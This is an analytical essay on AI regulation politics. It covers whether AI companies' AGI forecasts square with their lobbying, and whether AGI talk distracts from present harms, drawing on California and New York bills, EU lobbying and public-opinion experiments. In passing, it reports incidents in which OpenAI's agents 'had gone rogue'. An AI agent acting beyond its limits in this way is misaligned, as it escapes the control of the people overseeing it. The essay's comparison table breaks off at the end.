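At the Senate hearing in May 2025, Altman both forecast AGI by January 2029 and called a European-style approval process "disastrous". Critics see pairs of statements like this as a sign that AI companies do not mean what they say. Their charge runs roughly as follows:

1. A company says it may soon build AI that could cause a catastrophe.
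2. If it believed this and put public safety first, it would support binding rules to reduce the risk.
3. It opposes binding rules.
4. So either it does not believe its forecast or it puts its own interests first.

The charge applies only if a company predicts danger as well as AGI. A company that expects AGI soon and thinks it will be safe can oppose rules without contradicting itself. Even a company that fears a catastrophe may think a particular bill would do nothing to prevent it, so a lot depends on which rules the company opposed and what it wanted instead.

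### Who has made the charge

Saunders and Kokotajlo made this charge against OpenAI, their former employer, in August 2024. In their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for AI regulation, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". They contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had listed its objections to SB 1047, asked for changes and then judged the amended bill probably beneficial. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company strongly disagreed with this "mischaracterization" of its position, according to Windows Central.

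*Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety* reports that David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, told senators the following month that he saw "a disconnect" between chief executives who call for regulation and lobbyists who try to kill or hobble it. At the same hearing, Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, called it "jarring" that companies expected their technology to be so consequential but took the questions of how safe it must be and who decides so much less seriously. Her complaint is broader than the charge about lobbying, because a company could endorse every safety bill and still let launch dates determine how much testing it does.

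Among legislators, Sanders came closest to making this charge when he told Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg in August 2026 to "stand by your words", though he was asking them to pause development rather than to support a bill. Goldman had already reported in July 2024 that SB 1047 faced resistance even from companies and AI leaders who had previously called for regulation. After the May 2025 hearing, the blogger thezvi accused Altman of "opposing all meaningful regulation", which is a little unfair, since Altman also said at the hearing that "some policy is good".

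### The companies' records

| Company | Forecast | Position on particular bills |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Confident" in 2025 of AGI by January 2029 | Opposed SB 1047; now backs the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" possible from late 2026 or 2027 | Cautiously favourable to SB 1047 once amended; endorsed SB 53; opposed the ten-year moratorium |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis in October 2026: AGI in two to three years | Google opposed SB 1047 and asked the White House to preempt state frontier rules |
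| Meta | Superintelligence "now in sight" in July 2025 | Backed the moratorium; funds campaigns against state AI regulation |
| xAI | AGI is an explicit goal, with no date given | Sued over Colorado's AI Act |

Meta's forecast comes from an essay by Zuckerberg, which MacDailyNews' *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg* (2025) summarises. A year later he wrote that the question was who would have access to superintelligence, not whether it would exist, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). He worries most about one entity gaining too much control, according to the headline of Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Someone with that fear has reason to distrust a government that can decide who releases a model. Zuckerberg may badly underestimate the other dangers, but his lobbying fits his stated beliefs, so the charge of inconsistency mostly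 doesn't apply to him.

The charge is also weak against xAI. Colorado's law dealt with algorithmic discrimination, and a company can sue over such a law and still want strict rules on biological weapons. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, supported SB 1047, but he also runs the Center for AI Safety, so his support does not establish the company's view.

That leaves OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose leaders have all warned of serious danger and given early dates.

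### OpenAI in Brussels

The oldest evidence against OpenAI is from Europe. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used European Commission documents to show what the company asked for while the EU was drafting its AI Act. The draft set transparency, traceability and human oversight requirements for AI systems it classed as "high risk". In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials and expressed concern that the Act would class general-purpose systems as high risk by default.

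In September 2022 OpenAI followed up with a seven-page white paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it wrote of its language model, while conceding that people could put the model to high-risk uses. It made several requests:

- Legislators should drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if its text or images could pass for a person's work. OpenAI thought a duty to label AI content would be enough.
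- Some uses in education and employment should escape the high-risk class, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to select from, or writing job descriptions.
- Companies should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment.

The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 omitted the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose systems, so OpenAI's influence is hard to isolate.

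OpenAI sent the white paper before ChatGPT existed and eight months before Altman proposed licences to the Senate. That timing weakens the apparent proof of double-dealing in Perrigo's article, which appeared a month after Altman's testimony. A company can consistently hold that GPT-3 was not especially dangerous and that much more capable models should need a licence. OpenAI also told Perrigo that it had supported the separate category, with fewer duties, that legislators later added for powerful "foundation models".

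Altman's conduct in May 2023 is harder to excuse. In the same month as his testimony, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then said it had no plans to leave. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, made a better criticism than the charge of hypocrisy about AGI. He said OpenAI boasted to officials about its safety measures but refused when anyone proposed making them the legal minimum. Saunders and Kokotajlo said much the same about SB 1047. This criticism has force whatever OpenAI believed about the future, because a company that already takes a precaution should not find it ruinous when a law requires it, though the company does lose the freedom to drop the precaution and risks a lawsuit if it fails to comply.

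### Which rules they opposed

None of the three companies has opposed every rule on AI, and the charge is much stronger against some of their positions than others.

Anthropic's objections in 2024 were to the text of one bill, and the amendments met many of them. Amodei's remark in June 2024 that SB 1047 came too early is harder to defend. Eleven months earlier, he had told the Senate to aim for 2025 or 2026, and a bill that California passed in 2024 would barely have met that deadline.

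OpenAI said in 2024 that it wanted federal law instead of state law, and it named federal bills in its letter to Wiener. One would have given the new AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, another would have widened access to computing and other research resources, and a third would have paid for AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have placed a duty on AI developers. OpenAI was therefore opposing a binding state law in favour of a binding federal law that it had not yet found or proposed.

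In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI went further and asked for protection from state frontier rules and a "purely voluntary" federal partnership. If Congress had agreed, no American frontier AI law would have bound the company on its models' most dangerous capabilities. This is the strongest evidence for the charge, because OpenAI forecast AGI in the same document.

Google's position has softened since it asked for preemption that month. In June 2026 it proposed a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, or FARO, which industry would pay for and a federal agency would supervise. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) says that developers would certify themselves to FARO before releasing a "significantly more capable" model, and that auditors would at first check mainly whether a company had followed its own process. Google's own summary,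 *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), calls the audits "voluntary". The proposal is modest for a company whose laboratory chief, Hassabis, expects AGI within three years, though it fits his view that the wrong regulation would be worse than none.

Anthropic (on SB 53) and OpenAI (since 2026) have asked for rules that bind both themselves and their rivals. That position is consistent with predicting AGI, but it attracts the opposite suspicion, that the companies support regulation out of self-interest.

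### The companies' replies

Companies most often reply that differing state laws are too burdensome. In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) told Newsom that a patchwork could slow innovation "without improving safety", and asked him to imagine the Space Race with state-by-state rules impeding the development of transistors. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimated that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions.

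Matt Schruers, who heads the association, gave a more convincing example in December 2026. Some laws require online services to verify a user's age while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep to do it, Keith reports. Companies may struggle to meet both requirements, but these laws don't concern frontier models. State laws on frontier models are close to uniform, and OpenAI now praises them for it. Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, calls this convergence "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*.

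Another reply is that legislators draft duties badly. According to Windows Central, Altman said he had pushed for an agency to handle the big questions because a rule written into statute would be wrong within a year. People who expect very fast progress should take this seriously, since their forecasts imply that a detailed statute will soon be out of date. But it supports creating an agency that can make binding rules, and OpenAI's 2025 submission did not ask for one.

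Companies can also point to a collective action problem, the same competitive pressure that Anthropic and Bores cited in favour of a law. A developer under that pressure can believe its own warnings and keep racing, which explains much of what looks like hypocrisy inside the laboratories. It doesn't explain lobbying against a law that would bind every developer. Competitive pressure is a reason to oppose a law only if the rival a company fears is beyond that law's reach, as a Chinese company largely is.

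Critics can reply, with good reason, that the federal law companies preferred did not exist. Saunders and Kokotajlo told Newsom that Congress had said it would not pass meaningful AI regulation, and that if it ever did, it could override California's. Supporters of a federal law would therefore have lost very little by accepting a state one. As late as November 2026, Broadband Breakfast described the main federal efforts to displace state law over the past year as an order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, "none of them a statute". A company that expects AGI by January 2029 has more reason to accept an imperfect law now than a company that thinks AGI is decades away, which could reasonably wait for a better law.

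### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

On September 9, 2026, OpenAI asked for binding federal regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He asked Congress to act before it adjourned and require common tests, independent assessment, better cybersecurity, incident reports and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. These duties would apply to the handful of frontier laboratories, not to start-ups.

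Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) connected the call to the incidents in which OpenAI's own agents had gone rogue. Lehane cited Astra's capabilities, early evidence that AI was accelerating research, and an essay in which the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the rapid rise of machine intelligence called for "extreme caution". Pachocki's essay bears more clearly on policy than Altman's 2024 essay on superintelligence, because Lehane concluded from it that the industry needs shared standards for when to slow or stop development. Lehane added that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening yet and that nobody should pursue it until it was safe.

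Lehane also endorsed four California bills:

- SB 813, to designate independent organisations that can assess AI risks
- AB 1405, to set standards for AI auditors
- SB 1119, to protect young people who use companion chatbots
- AB 1864, to make companies that synthesise genes screen their orders

He acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. But OpenAI had told the Senate in 2025 to expect AGI within four years, so it should not have needed a jump in capabilities in 2026 to persuade it that rules were urgent. Perhaps it held its forecast less firmly than Altman's "confident" implied. Seeing a danger may also move people more than predicting it does, or the politics may have changed. The July break-in cannot be the whole reason, since OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance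 of frontier AI* (2026) had already proposed a federal framework on June 3.

The call was also less specific about federal legislation than about California's. Lehane named no federal bill, saying only that OpenAI expected to support legislation that materially raised the bar. The four state bills he named had already passed the legislature, so his endorsement could affect only Newsom's decision. Pielemeier and colleagues note that OpenAI wants a stronger federal testing centre but does not address whether the centre should be able to halt a release. Even so, the call was a large change from "purely voluntary". The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* observes that the proposal is close to the system that the EU had just agreed to scale back.

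### The opposite suspicion

Companies that support rules are instead accused of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. Bruce Yandle later described coalitions of "bootleggers and Baptists", named after bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers profited from. On this theory, a rule can serve a company's interests even if the danger is real and many of the rule's supporters are sincere.

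Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that David Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of being "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" damaging start-ups. Sacks was responding to an essay by Clark that described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and urged companies to be open about what they were building, according to 404 Media.

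Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a week later Amodei rebutted the claims and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company. But agreeing with the White House on other subjects does not answer an accusation about motive.

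The text of the laws is better evidence against the charge that Anthropic promotes AI safety rules for commercial gain. SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed the month before, puts its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so it could hardly have crushed start-ups. Anthropic's largest competitors already published safety frameworks, so the law added little to their burden. State legislators also introduced more than 1,100 AI bills that year, far more than one company could plausibly have inspired. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the idea that AI safety is a mere commercial tactic "a convenient line" for people who want to accelerate AI. Bengio, Hinton and Russell had all given similar warnings, and none of them depended on Anthropic winning customers.

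Capture is a more serious worry with other proposals. Licensing is the classic case, because established companies can afford the process and newcomers may not be able to. Altman suggested it in 2023, and Microsoft proposed licences that year for both powerful models and the data centres that train them. Strict liability for misuse of open models would hurt Meta far more than Anthropic. Industry representatives would help govern Google's FARO, and a critic argued in Tech Policy Press that Google was also helping to define which harms count as AI problems. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* includes state bar associations among its models for FARO. Those associations set standards for lawyers but also help decide who may become one.

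OpenAI now attracts this suspicion too. When it asked California in August 2026 to add rules to SB 53, Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought preventing a catastrophe might be part of OpenAI's intention, but not all of it.

### Conduct that would tell sincerity from strategy

If critics treat opposing a rule as proof that a company is insincere and supporting one as proof that it is scheming, no company can show good faith. Critics need to look for conduct that a sincere company would find worthwhile and a cynical one would avoid.

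The best sign of a company's sincerity is support for a rule that works against its interests. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the final votes, when most industry groups still objected, and its stance on state regulation led to a public fight with the White House. But the law required little of the company, so this is moderate evidence at most. Support for a government power to block the company's own next release would be stronger evidence. Anthropic's published framework calls for a new agency that could block dangerous models, according to Pielemeier and colleagues, but its leaked draft bill left the decision to a court. thezvi thought this looked like putting business interests first. Worry about political abuse of the power would explain it equally well, particularly after the company's quarrel with Sacks.

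Political spending is better evidence of a position than an essay. OpenAI says it has supported New York's RAISE Act, while its president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund the super PAC that campaigned against the law's sponsor. The donations are Brockman's and not the company's, but a legislator could reasonably give the super PAC's advertisements more weight than OpenAI's stated support. Meta's spending is consistent with its stated views. Platformer reports that Meta has created four political committees to fight state AI regulation and planned to spend $65 million in 2026. It later took back $25 million of that, according to thezvi.

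Private lobbying is also more revealing than public statements, which is why the Brussels white paper and Anthropic's leaked draft attracted so much attention. The Massachusetts Senate has considered requiring large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the companies disagree about the proposal. OpenAI says it supports independent audits in the state's legislation. Each company will show how much auditing it is willing to accept through the amendments it requests on how often evaluators come, who chooses them and what they may see.

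## The objection that talk of AGI distracts from present harms

Some critics care little whether companies believe their own forecasts. They object that talk of AGI takes up time lawmakers could spend on people AI has already harmed, such as an applicant whom a hiring program wrongly rejected or a student whose classmates made a fake nude photograph of her.

### How the critics put it

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper criticising large language models. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on the paper rejected the letter in a statement on the website of DAIR (2023), a research institute she founded. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the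 harms AI was already causing, such as the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft" and the concentration of power in a few companies.

They also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from companies to machines. If AI seems to be a creature that will arrive whatever anyone does, nobody seems to have chosen to build it. They asked for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media, and answer for what their products generate. Margaret Mitchell, another co-author, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

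Mitchell, who later told the Senate that aiming for AGI might itself be a mistake, developed that view with 15 co-authors in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025). The paper lists six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and wrongly assume they share a goal. Another is "generality debt", which means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The paper recommends that researchers pursue many specific goals and give the people affected a say in choosing them. Its subject is research goals, but generality debt matters for regulation too, because a regulator cannot easily test a product that its maker says can do anything.

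The most political version of this objection is in *The AGI Mythology*, a 2025 chapter from the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. The chapter calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so large that it takes priority over everything else. It gives the example of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed data centres' harm to the climate by arguing that AGI had the best chance of solving climate change. The chapter says the prospect of AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI that people already live with. It also blames those who warn of extinction, arguing that describing AI as all-powerful helps to sell it and encourages an arms race with China.

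Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are less hostile to the subject. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, discusses misuse, accidents and misaligned systems, but argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse. They prefer resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In a talk of the same name based on the essay, Narayanan says he expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". A reviewer for the legal site Jotwell points out that their argument does not extend to laws on current harms such as deepfakes, so a legislator could accept it and still regulate AI heavily.

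These critics make at least four claims between them:

- The dates for AGI have no sound basis.
- Lawmakers have limited attention, so AGI takes some of it away from present harms.
- Talk of AGI flatters the companies building it and helps them raise money.
- It produces weak laws.

Only the second claim is about distraction. It could be true even if the predicted dates for AGI are right, since a sound warning about AGI can still draw attention away from present harms.

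### Unfounded dates, flattered companies and weak laws

On dates, AI Now cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about method, so a respondent could give that answer and still expect a better method within five years. Experts have also tended to underestimate progress since then. The critics have a stronger point when they complain that AGI has no agreed definition, which has made Altman's forecast to the Senate so hard to score.

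AGI talk very likely helps companies raise money, but the distraction objection can be useful to them too. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned in November 2023 that speculative predictions could crowd out "proximate challenges", and Krishnan of the White House called imminent AGI "a distraction" while opposing state rules. A developer that wants no law on frontier models has good reason to say that lawmakers should focus on other issues. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) doubts that warnings of extinction caused the investment boom. Its simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the resulting rush to build AI then made people more worried. That seems right about how the boom began, though predictions of AGI may well have increased investment since.

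The claim about weak laws fits California's SB 53, which lets each company decide what its safety framework says. But fear of catastrophe also produced the strictest bills. SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned the release of some models. They failed because governors and industry objected, not because their sponsors were focused on future risks. DAIR's statement itself asked for a transparency law, though one about training data.

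### Testing the effect on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran the best direct test of the claim that talk of AGI draws attention away from present harms. Their three online experiments involved 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI destroying humanity or escaping control. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only their content would differ.

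Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely the harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be. If warnings of catastrophe distract people from immediate harms, participants who read such warnings should have rated those harms lower.

| Effect of reading about existential risk on ratings of | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
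|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. Their effect on worry about immediate harms was usually positive too, but only the +0.18 effect in the first experiment was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

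The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The distraction claim predicts such a fall, since people who have just read about extinction might find biased software less important. But the third experiment was larger and did not reproduce it. Its published figures imply a range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a substantial fall is unlikely. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

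Reading five headlines once is very different from years of news coverage, and Hoes described her findings cautiously. She told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post from the safety side, went further, saying the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments cannot support that, because they measured only what members of the public thought.

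A later study suggests that warnings of extinction do not hold the public's attention very well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. The researchers work for advocacy and campaign groups and were looking for messages that mobilise people. They did not test whether one worry displaces another. But if they are right, people who fear AGI have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

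### Committee time and money

People can become more worried about two things at once, but a committee has a limited number of days before a session ends, and a lobbyist who spends the week on one bill has less time for the next. Legislators could therefore neglect present harms even while voters worry about them as much as ever. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, likewise notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding and regulatory attention. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, raised this concern in October 2023, when she said that putting hypothetical harms first shifts "valuable resources and legislative attention".

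*Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from late 2023, looked for signs that concern about existential risk had drawn attention away from present harms. Its author works in AI governance and leans towards the existential-risk side, but much of the evidence is easy to check. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models. Members of Congress had introduced bills on deepfakes, elections and workers' rights since the spring. The Ford Foundation had granted the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, then $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year.

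Some of the evidence pointed the other way. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. In the author's statistical model, more searches about existential risk were associated with fewer about AI and copyright, but with more for the Algorithmic Justice League. The author admits that the model probably omits other causes.

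Rising funding for work on present harms doesn't fully answer Buolamwini's objection, because funding for work on catastrophic risks can grow faster, and a legislator may listen mostly to the better-funded side. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* claims that political energy in the United States, Britain and the EU now "clusters around future, speculative systems". That claim fits poorly with American state legislation, since very few of the AI laws that states passed in 2025 dealt with catastrophic risk. Congress also passed a law against sexual deepfakes that year, but it still had not passed a frontier AI law as of December 2026.

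The most specific evidence of influence inside Congress came in October 2023, when Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon's money came largely from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that is backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and has spent heavily on reducing catastrophic AI risks. Critics feared that the fellows would steer lawmakers towards speculative dangers and towards licensing rules that suited the largest companies. Horizon replied that it did not promote particular policies.

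The worry is reasonable even if Horizon never told a fellow what to think. Few congressional offices have staff who understand AI, so whoever supplies such staff can influence which questions seem urgent. But the offices choose to take fellows because they lack that expertise, and they would depend on fellows less if the government hired more technical staff, as Toner advised the Senate. Congress has not passed a licensing law, so any influence the fellows had was not enough to produce one. It may still have affected which problems their offices had time for, and that would not show up in published votes or budgets.

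### California's 2025 session

A closer comparison is possible in California, where the legislature considered bills on both kinds of harm in the same few weeks of September 2025. SB 53 covered catastrophic risk. AB 1018, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covered automated systems that make or influence what the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision systems* (2025) calls "consequential decisions", in areas such as employment, housing and health care. The state's labour federation sponsored SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which covered software that manages workers.

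| | SB 53 | AB 1018 | SB 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would have to comply | A few large AI developers | Developers of decision systems, and the businesses and public bodies using them | Employers |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents | Test for bias, tell people when a system judges them, correct errors within 30 days | Tell workers about such systems; do not discipline or fire anyone by software alone |
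| Outcome | Signed September 29 | Paused September 12 | Vetoed October 13 |

Someone who believes the distraction claim could point to the last row, where the bill about hypothetical disasters became law and the two about people's jobs and homes did not. AB 1331, which would have restricted surveillance of workers in places such as locker rooms, also failed.

But the legislature still found time to pass SB 7. The Senate vote was 28 to 9, according to the California Legislature's *Employment* analysis, close to its 29 to 8 vote for SB 53. Wiener, SB 53's author, voted for it. SB 7 failed because Newsom vetoed it. Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) reports that he objected to "overly broad restrictions" on employers and said that upcoming privacy-agency rules partly covered the same uses. He also complained that the bill did not directly address misuse, according to the National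 Law Review. Signing a famous AI safety law two weeks earlier may have made the veto easier to defend. Newsom was unlikely to say so, and his stated reasons neither support that theory nor rule it out.

AB 1018 had passed the Assembly and two Senate committees, with 48 organisations supporting it by June, according to EPIC's *Strong Bill Protecting Consumers from Harms of Automated Decision Systems* (2025). By September it had more than 70 opponents. LAist's *Why California backed off again from ambitious AI regulation* lists hospitals, venture capital firms and technology companies among them, along with the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts. The council estimated that the bill would cost the state up to $300 million a year. In its *Senate Floor Alert*, it asked legislators to vote no unless they exempted the courts.

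Those costs are uncertain. A state report had found, implausibly, that no state agency used high-risk automated systems at all, and the estimates surprised Bauer-Kahan. But a hospital or a court had reason to fight AB 1018 and not SB 53, which applied only to companies training enormous models. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, which sponsored AB 1018, said she had seen more lobbyists in the Senate that week trying to kill it than trying to kill any other AI bill. Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) also attributes the outcome partly to the industry's concerns.

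Wiener was probably carrying out Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's decision when he asked for AB 1018 to be moved to the inactive file in the Senate, where she does not sit. BillTrack50 dates the move to September 13, which looks suspicious because the Senate passed SB 53 the same day. However, Bauer-Kahan had announced the pause on September 12 to allow talks with Newsom's office and others, according to her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025).

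The best evidence that SB 53 hurt AB 1018 comes from Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who audits algorithms for discrimination. She told CalMatters, whose report LAist republished, that it was disappointing that AB 1018 "isn't the priority for AI policy folks at this time". More help from people who worked on SB 53 might have improved AB 1018's chances. But Raji also blamed corporate influence, and a few more advocates seem unlikely to have outweighed the hospitals, the courts and the technology industry together.

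The bill's history also counts against the distraction claim. Bauer-Kahan had been trying to pass it for three years, so her first attempt failed before Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. That year Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed more than a dozen AI bills on specific, known risks, the opposite of what the claim predicts. Bills unrelated to AGI met similar resistance in 2025. LAist's *California lawmakers kill plans to curb AI-manipulated prices* reports that legislators narrowed a ban on using personal data to set prices so that it covered only grocery stores, and dropped a bill that would have made data centres disclose their energy use.

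Lobbying and compliance costs therefore explain the different outcomes better than competition for attention does. They also suggest that SB 53 was easier to pass partly because it required little of a few rich companies, whereas a serious law on present harms has to change how thousands of organisations treat people.

### Where the two camps have worked together

In the debate over the EU's AI Act, the people who objected most to AGI talk also wanted strict rules for general-purpose models. In April 2023, two weeks after the DAIR statement, Gebru and AI Now's directors joined more than 50 experts and organisations in urging the EU to cover these models in the Act. They argued that a developer's choices about data and design affect every product later built on a model, and that developers should not be able to escape responsibility with a legal disclaimer. The Future of Life Institute, whose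 letter Gebru had just condemned, also wanted the Act to cover these models.

That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties on such models with codes of conduct. The final deal in December kept binding duties, with heavier ones for models above the Act's compute threshold. Regulating the model itself appealed to both camps because any bias or danger in a model spreads to every product built on it.

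Critics focused on present harms and those worried about catastrophic risks were on the same side again in 2025, when both opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In May, 141 organisations, including civil rights groups, unions of technology workers and academic centres, wrote to Congress that the moratorium would leave companies unaccountable even for harm they could foresee. A bipartisan group of 260 state legislators sent a separate letter opposing it in June. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is also concerned about catastrophic risks, campaigned against the moratorium, and Amodei opposed it too. The Senate removed the provision.

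Opposing a ban on state laws is easier than agreeing on a law, because each group can defend a different state statute. The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 could have divided them, because it would have overridden some California rules, on training data and watermarks, of the kind DAIR had asked for in its statement. Losing those rules would have directly set back people concerned with present harms, and the loss would have resulted from a bargain over preemption, regardless of how much attention Congress gave each subject.

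### What safety advocates concede

Few advocates of frontier safety laws deny that present harms are real, and both Amodei and Wiener acknowledged them while arguing for rules on catastrophic risk. The Effective Altruism Forum post concedes that the British summit is some evidence that talk of AGI crowds out attention to present harms. It also suggests that people should argue about how large the risks are, because agreeing on that would end the dispute over distraction.

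Agreement on the risks would settle much of the dispute, but not who bears the harm from mistakes in the meantime. Raji wants tenants to know when software has rejected them so that they can appeal, and a public safety framework from OpenAI does not help those tenants. A bias test for hiring software, in turn, would not reveal whether a model can help a novice make a virus. Audits, whistleblower protection and more technical staff in government could help with both problems, which is why Harris found so little disagreement on policy among people who disagreed about extinction.

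The camps disagree most about measures that would slow or stop development. Narayanan and Kapoor think that drastic action against superintelligence would do harm, while Sanders wants a pause until a new agency can write rules. In 2023, DAIR's authors rejected the six-month pause as a response to imaginary minds, but they denied that the race to build larger models was inevitable and wanted regulation to constrain it.

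## Whether the claims changed what became law

Critics who say talk of AGI crowds out other subjects assume it influences lawmakers. A claim that AGI or a dangerous capability is near might lead a legislator to introduce a bill, add a clause to one, change their vote, or help block a bill. Showing that it did requires evidence that the people deciding were responding to the claim, and some reason to think they would have acted differently without it.

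There is little evidence on whether short-timeline claims changed what became law. Legislators hear many arguments for the same bill and rarely say which one persuaded them, and the reasons they give in public may just be the ones that sound best. There are also very few cases to compare. Suppose six factors might decide a bill's fate (a near date for dangerous AI, child safety, federalism, donor money, party control and a recent incident), and each is either present or absent. These factors can combine in 64 ways, and seven fights can cover at most seven of them. The fights weren't independent either, since New York borrowed much of California's text.

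### The seven fights compared

| Fight | Who argued that advanced AI was near | Main argument on the other side | Reasons the deciders gave | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate hearings, 2023–24 | Amodei on biological weapons; Bengio; Saunders | Regulate uses, not models | Blumenthal: Congress acted too late on social media | A framework, but no law |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Bengio, Hinton, laboratory employees, Amodei | The risks are hypothetical; leave them to Congress | Newsom: the bill goes by a model's size, not its use | Vetoed |
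| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | OpenAI, for preemption; Amodei, against the ban | Protect children, consumers and states' powers | Blackburn and Cantwell: the same | Senate removed it |
| SB 53, 2025 | AI companies, in their own test reports | Cost and confidentiality | Newsom: there is no federal framework | Signed |
| RAISE Act, 2025–26 | Bores and Gounardes, citing OpenAI | Cost; effect on innovation | Hochul: the duties are not specific enough | Signed, without its release ban |
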